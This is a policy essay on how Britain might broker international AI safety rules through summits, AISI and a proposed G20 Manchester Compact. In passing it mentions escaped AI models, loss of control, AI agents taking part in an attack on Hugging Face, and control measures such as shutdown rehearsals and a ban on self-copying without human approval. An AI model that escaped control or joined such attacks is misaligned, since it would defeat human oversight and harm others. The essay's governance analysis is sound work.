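In an emergency, ministers could order a data centre near London to disconnect an escaped model, but not one in Texas. They face the same limit when they try to prevent an emergency. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. These figures are approximate because Epoch's data covered only a minority of the clusters.

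As an invented example, suppose ten companies could each build a dangerous system, and each had a 1% chance a year of losing control of it. The chance that at least one company lost control in a given year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A British law that made one of the ten perfectly safe would reduce this to about 8.6%. To reduce the risk much further, Britain has to persuade governments and companies elsewhere to act.

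### Five means of influence

British Prime Ministers have relied most on hosting international meetings. A host proposes the subject, circulates the first draft and chooses many of the guests, so a country with few chips can still shape what others discuss. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Associated Press that Britain has an independent spirit and a long record in international discussions. The same article notes that Britain pioneered AI but is not competing with the two countries that now dominate it. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham similarly offers Britain as an honest broker.

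Britain's second means of influence is AISI's expertise. Few governments can test a frontier model themselves, and Burnham has said he will open the institute's capabilities to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street. This gives them a reason to work with Britain, but only while AISI has access to the models. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September, it also gave no other institute outside the United States access before release, the Greek site Reporter.gr reports. Britain would therefore have known no more about the model than the countries asking for its help.

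Because Google DeepMind is based in Britain, ministers can talk to a leading AI developer and partly regulate it. Its chair, Demis Hassabis, is also credible when he speaks to other governments. But an American company has owned DeepMind since 2014 and could move sensitive work abroad.

Britain could use access to its market to win concessions. It is the third-largest AI market after the United States and China, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, but it is too small to make American companies defy the White House. Britain would have more influence if it imposed the same testing conditions as the European Union, Japan and Canada, because all those customers together would be much harder for a company to give up.

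Lastly, Britain can work through its alliances, above all the one with Washington. On 22 September Burnham announced a partnership between British defence officials and the Pentagon's AI office to protect critical infrastructure. The same month, despite the countries' close military relationship, the White House reportedly requested a delay in AISI's access to new American models.

### What followed Bletchley

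At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments including the United States and China agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They promised to study the risks together and meet again, but did not agree to any restrictions. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed with the leading companies that governments should help to test new models before release.

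| Summit | Who backed the main text | What it said about extreme risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Warned of catastrophic harm and problems of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Promised work on shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the US or the UK | Very little |
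| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US, China and the UK | Very little, and its measures were voluntary |

The governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, agreed to lead. A hundred experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from a panel representing 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) says the British technology department provided operational support. The report sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole. It summarises the evidence without recommending policies, which probably made it easier for Chinese and American representatives to sit on the same panel. But the United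 States declined to back the second edition, published in February 2026, *Time* reported.

At Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety policy before the Paris summit, to say which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025. That is progress from 2023, when hardly any had one. But the companies set their own thresholds, and nobody can penalise one that raises its threshold when a competitor catches up. The governments at Seoul had hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds ready for Paris, but the summit agreed none.

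The institutes did better at working together. Britain, the United States, seven other countries and the EU launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have run joint tests and compared their methods, so that results from Singapore and London mean roughly the same thing. Around the time of the launch, the British and American institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name and made Britain its coordinator. China has never been a member. Membership does not oblige any country to share a model, so the network could not help when AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1.

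The first two summits did more to inform governments than to restrain developers. Governments gained a shared scientific summary and people who can test models, both of which would have taken longer without Bletchley. No promise made at either summit legally binds a developer.

### Paris and New Delhi

Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, saying it was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The complaint was fair, because the text was mostly about access to AI, work and the environment. Kyle said that week that losing control of AGI would be catastrophic, and a government that believed this had good reason to want more from the declaration.

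Many people suspected another reason, because the only other prominent country to refuse was the United States. Downing Street denied following Washington. An unnamed Labour MP told *The Guardian* that Britain had little choice but to be "downstream of the US", and that American companies might stop working with AISI if Britain seemed too restrictive. Both explanations could be true. Because China signed and Britain did not, it is harder for Britain to present itself as neutral between China and the United States.

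France had deliberately turned the summit towards investment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, says that the meeting signalled a commitment to accelerating AI and that the appetite for significant regulation appeared to have waned. It also notes that the heads of the leading AI companies were by then predicting AGI within a few years.

India called its event the AI Impact Summit and focused on spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. Safety was one of its seven themes. Britain signed the declaration this time, and announced grants that week for research on keeping AI under human control. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, told delegates that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI".

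Each summit since Seoul has produced a text with more signatories but weaker commitments on extreme risks. India had good reason to choose its summit's subject, since most countries will never host a frontier laboratory and are more likely to need affordable AI than rules for building it. But the change left governments with no regular meeting to discuss loss of control, and Burnham wants the G20 to fill that gap.

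### The Manchester Compact

Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted one set of global principles and standards for AI, according to the Lithuanian report *Andy Burnhamas* on klaipeda.diena.lt. G20 leaders are due to agree the resulting Manchester Compact on 27 and 28 November 2027. The G20's 19 countries, the EU and the African Union together produce 85% of the world's output, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*. The group includes the home governments of nearly all the leading AI developers. But it cannot make law, and it works by consensus, so any member can hold up an agreement.

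The compact would rest on four principles:

- Humans stay in control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of Burnham's four principles limits how capable AI may become or how fast companies may develop it, so a company could in principle satisfy all four while automating its research as quickly as possible. Amodei went further in his November essay, where his proposals for legislation included measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK.

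The government has not said whether the compact would be binding, whether companies would sign it, which models it would cover or what would happen to a country that broke it. Burnham and his team were still working on the principles the weekend before he presented them, according to a Politico analysis summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Lord Clement-Jones told a conference that week that the principles needed a great deal more work, and a Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

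Some British officials plan to seek agreement first on technical standards that the companies could largely supervise themselves. Many of these standards are already under discussion. The officials would later seek a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. To begin, Downing Street has promised that AISI will publish details of proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami this December. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, does not expect fully formed standards, because those would take years to develop.

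The Miami summit is unlikely to achieve much on AI. The American hosts are not expected to hold a separate session on it, and the war in Ukraine will probably dominate. British officials plan to raise the four principles in private. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British Prime Ministers, told Politico that the officials' meetings in December or January and in March usually settle what a summit will try to agree. Britain therefore has until about March 2027 to say what it wants. Burnham has said that waiting until November 2027 to agree safeguards would be too late.

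### What somebody would have to check

A promise to keep humans in control reassures other countries only if they can find out whether the developers have kept it.

| Principle | What to check | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Whether staff can notice and interrupt a misbehaving model, including one used only inside the company | Evaluators with access to the company's own systems |
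| Openness about risks | Whether incident reports are complete and prompt | A regulator that can compare them with computer logs and hear from whistleblowers |
| Independent checks | Whether the experts saw what they needed and could publish it | A public body that approves the experts |
| Public benefit | Whether safeguards stop criminals from misusing a model | AISI and similar institutes |

The first principle is the most relevant to existential risk and the hardest to verify. Given AISI's doubts about current safety techniques, inspectors could not honestly certify that a much more capable system is controllable. The compact could instead include narrower requirements, such as having a person approve each stage of automated AI research or having companies rehearse shutting down the models they use internally. Inspectors could check both, but a company that passed might still lose control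 of a capable enough system.

Incident reports have a different weakness, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. OpenAI, for example, was slow to discover its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. If a country reported no incidents for a year, its laboratories might be very safe, or they might not be looking for incidents. Inspectors would need to examine how a laboratory monitors its agents as well as what it reports.

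The United States may soon have part of what the third principle requires. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed under a voluntary accord with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company that hires its own auditor can replace it, much as banks before the 2008 crisis could choose which agency rated their products. Britain could propose that these auditors use methods agreed with AISI and send their findings to governments. This would build on what Washington has already accepted, without requiring a new international body.

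Half of the fourth principle is fairly easy to test, since AISI already tries to break models' safeguards. Nobody could verify the other half, that AI is "a force for good", but countries will want the phrase as a promise of some of the benefits.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a country's records. AI inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but neither would show whether the machines were training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. Inspectors would have to examine what the machines were running, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China admitting the other's officials to its best laboratories. Most likely, each country would check its own companies using shared methods. The institutes' network, which does not include China, already does some of this.

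### The King's principles

King Charles has brought some AI companies closer to a common statement, but not to an enforceable commitment. On 17 September he met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland and warned of "existential dangers" if the technology fell into the wrong hands. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the meeting that each company should hold back products it considers unsafe, as it always has. Huang has criticised calls for an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026). The chair of a Chinese expert committee on AI governance also took part, according to Reporter.gr, so the guest list extended beyond Britain's allies.

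Private talks run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then produced the ten Dumfries House Principles. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic helped to develop them, and the foundation published them on 4 December while the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace. The principles require humans to remain in control of AI and describe caution at the frontier as common sense, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). They also cover work, education, the environment and the fair sharing of benefits.

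The foundation does not intend the principles to prescribe a system of regulation, and IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) lists no deadline, inspection or penalty. That helps explain how Huang's company and Anthropic, whose chief executive wants to slow the industry down, could both take part. George Osborne, the former Chancellor who now works for OpenAI, said on the day that safety should set the pace of progress. Burnham could quote that remark when he asks OpenAI to accept something more specific.

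### What Washington and Beijing would accept

The American government has already opposed much of what a strong compact would need. In September, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Kratsios argued for lighter rules at a G20 gathering that week, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (Moveable Feed, 2026) says members then approved American-backed guidelines on "flexible" governance, which China also signed. Moveable Feed is a commentator's newsletter and a weak source for this, but if it is right, Burnham will be asking the same governments for something much stricter 14 months later.

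Trump said in a post quoted by the Associated Press that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. His administration treats AI largely as a race against China, and would see anything that slowed American companies as helping China.

China is more willing to sign international declarations. It supported those at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But Reporter.gr notes that China is suspicious when American companies call for a joint slowdown. American export controls already limit the chips China can buy, and a freeze at today's level would leave its companies behind. Instead of joining a British compact, Chinese leaders could plausibly build support for their own organisation among poorer countries.

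The US and Chinese governments have still managed some limited agreements. In September, Axios reported that they would open a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November, he and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work. Washington tightened a ban on Chinese companies at about the same time.

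This leaves room for measures that help both countries without slowing either, such as warning each other about escaped systems, sharing ways to detect them and keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions. A common definition of an AI incident might also be achievable. An inspectorate, a limit on training runs and the worldwide ban that Sobel's bill would oblige Britain to seek all look unachievable under this American administration.

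### Can a middle power broker a deal?

When Gordon Brown hosted the G20 in April 2009, he won pledges of $1.1 trillion to support the world economy. By then banks had failed, trade was collapsing, every leader at the table wanted help, and President Obama supported a deal. Optimists in London remember Brown's success, and Burnham's statement in September compared AI with the financial crisis. But in 2027 the host will have to persuade governments that disagree about whether there is a crisis.

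Older treaties are more instructive. Harold Macmillan spent years urging American presidents to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and in 1963 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed one. They could not agree on inspections to tell an underground test from an earthquake, so they banned tests only in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating without inspections. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and little power, campaigned at the UN from 1958 for a rule against their spread. The superpowers later turned the idea into a treaty because it suited them both. Canada led the effort that produced a treaty banning landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries have joined it, but the United States, China and Russia have not.

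A treaty on the Canadian model would do little about superintelligence, since the countries most likely to build it would not be members. It could still help with smaller harms, because its members could refuse to buy untested systems. The British and Irish examples are better models for AI, and in both the large powers came to want an agreement. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the foreign affairs institute Chatham House, that Britain can use the G20 to lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China to join. When *The Economist* asked Burnham whether Britain could bring the two countries together on supervising AI, he said "that feels challenging", as Hornung (2026) reported in *Putin not invited to next year's G20 in Manchester*.

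A middle power can prepare an agreement before the large powers want one. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. It recommends setting up diplomatic back-channels and expert networks beforehand, like Cold War hotlines. Britain is well placed to do this because AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are already in contact with their foreign counterparts. If an AI system caused a disaster in 2027, governments would look for a text they could adopt within days, and a carefully drafted Manchester Compact might be the only one available.

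Unofficial talks have already produced some usable wording. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), says that expert meetings at Ditchley and in Beijing agreed on the need to prevent loss of control and influenced later official negotiations. In Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Burnham's first principle is vaguer than their statement. If he adopted their wording, he could show both governments that some of their own leading scientists had already endorsed it.

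Other middle powers might help. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says these countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should encourage them. A senior figure familiar with the government's discussions described the plan to Politico as something like a coalition of the willing, the name used for the group of countries supporting Ukraine. That group has spent nearly two years on a postwar security plan that it has not yet put into effect.

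### Do summits replace action at home?

Critics can point out that two Prime Ministers have now each announced an international meeting on AI without a law to go with it. Burnham wants other countries to make developers report incidents, but British law does not yet require Google DeepMind to do so. A summit also lets ministers appear to be taking action, and they can blame other governments if it fails.

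The record does not show that the summits caused the delay, though. Labour's bill stalled in 2024 and 2025, when Britain hosted no summit. Bletchley also led to action at home, since Sunak used it to launch AISI as a permanent body. Without a summit to host, he might have left the taskforce as a temporary team, which Starmer could have closed more easily.

British climate policy shows that domestic law and diplomacy can support each other. Parliament set a legal target of net zero emissions in 2019, two years before Britain hosted the UN climate conference in Glasgow, so British negotiators could point to their own target when they asked other countries to set theirs. Burnham has no equivalent for AI. If he introduced duties to report incidents and give notice of large training runs by March, his officials could take a working example to the meeting that shapes the compact.
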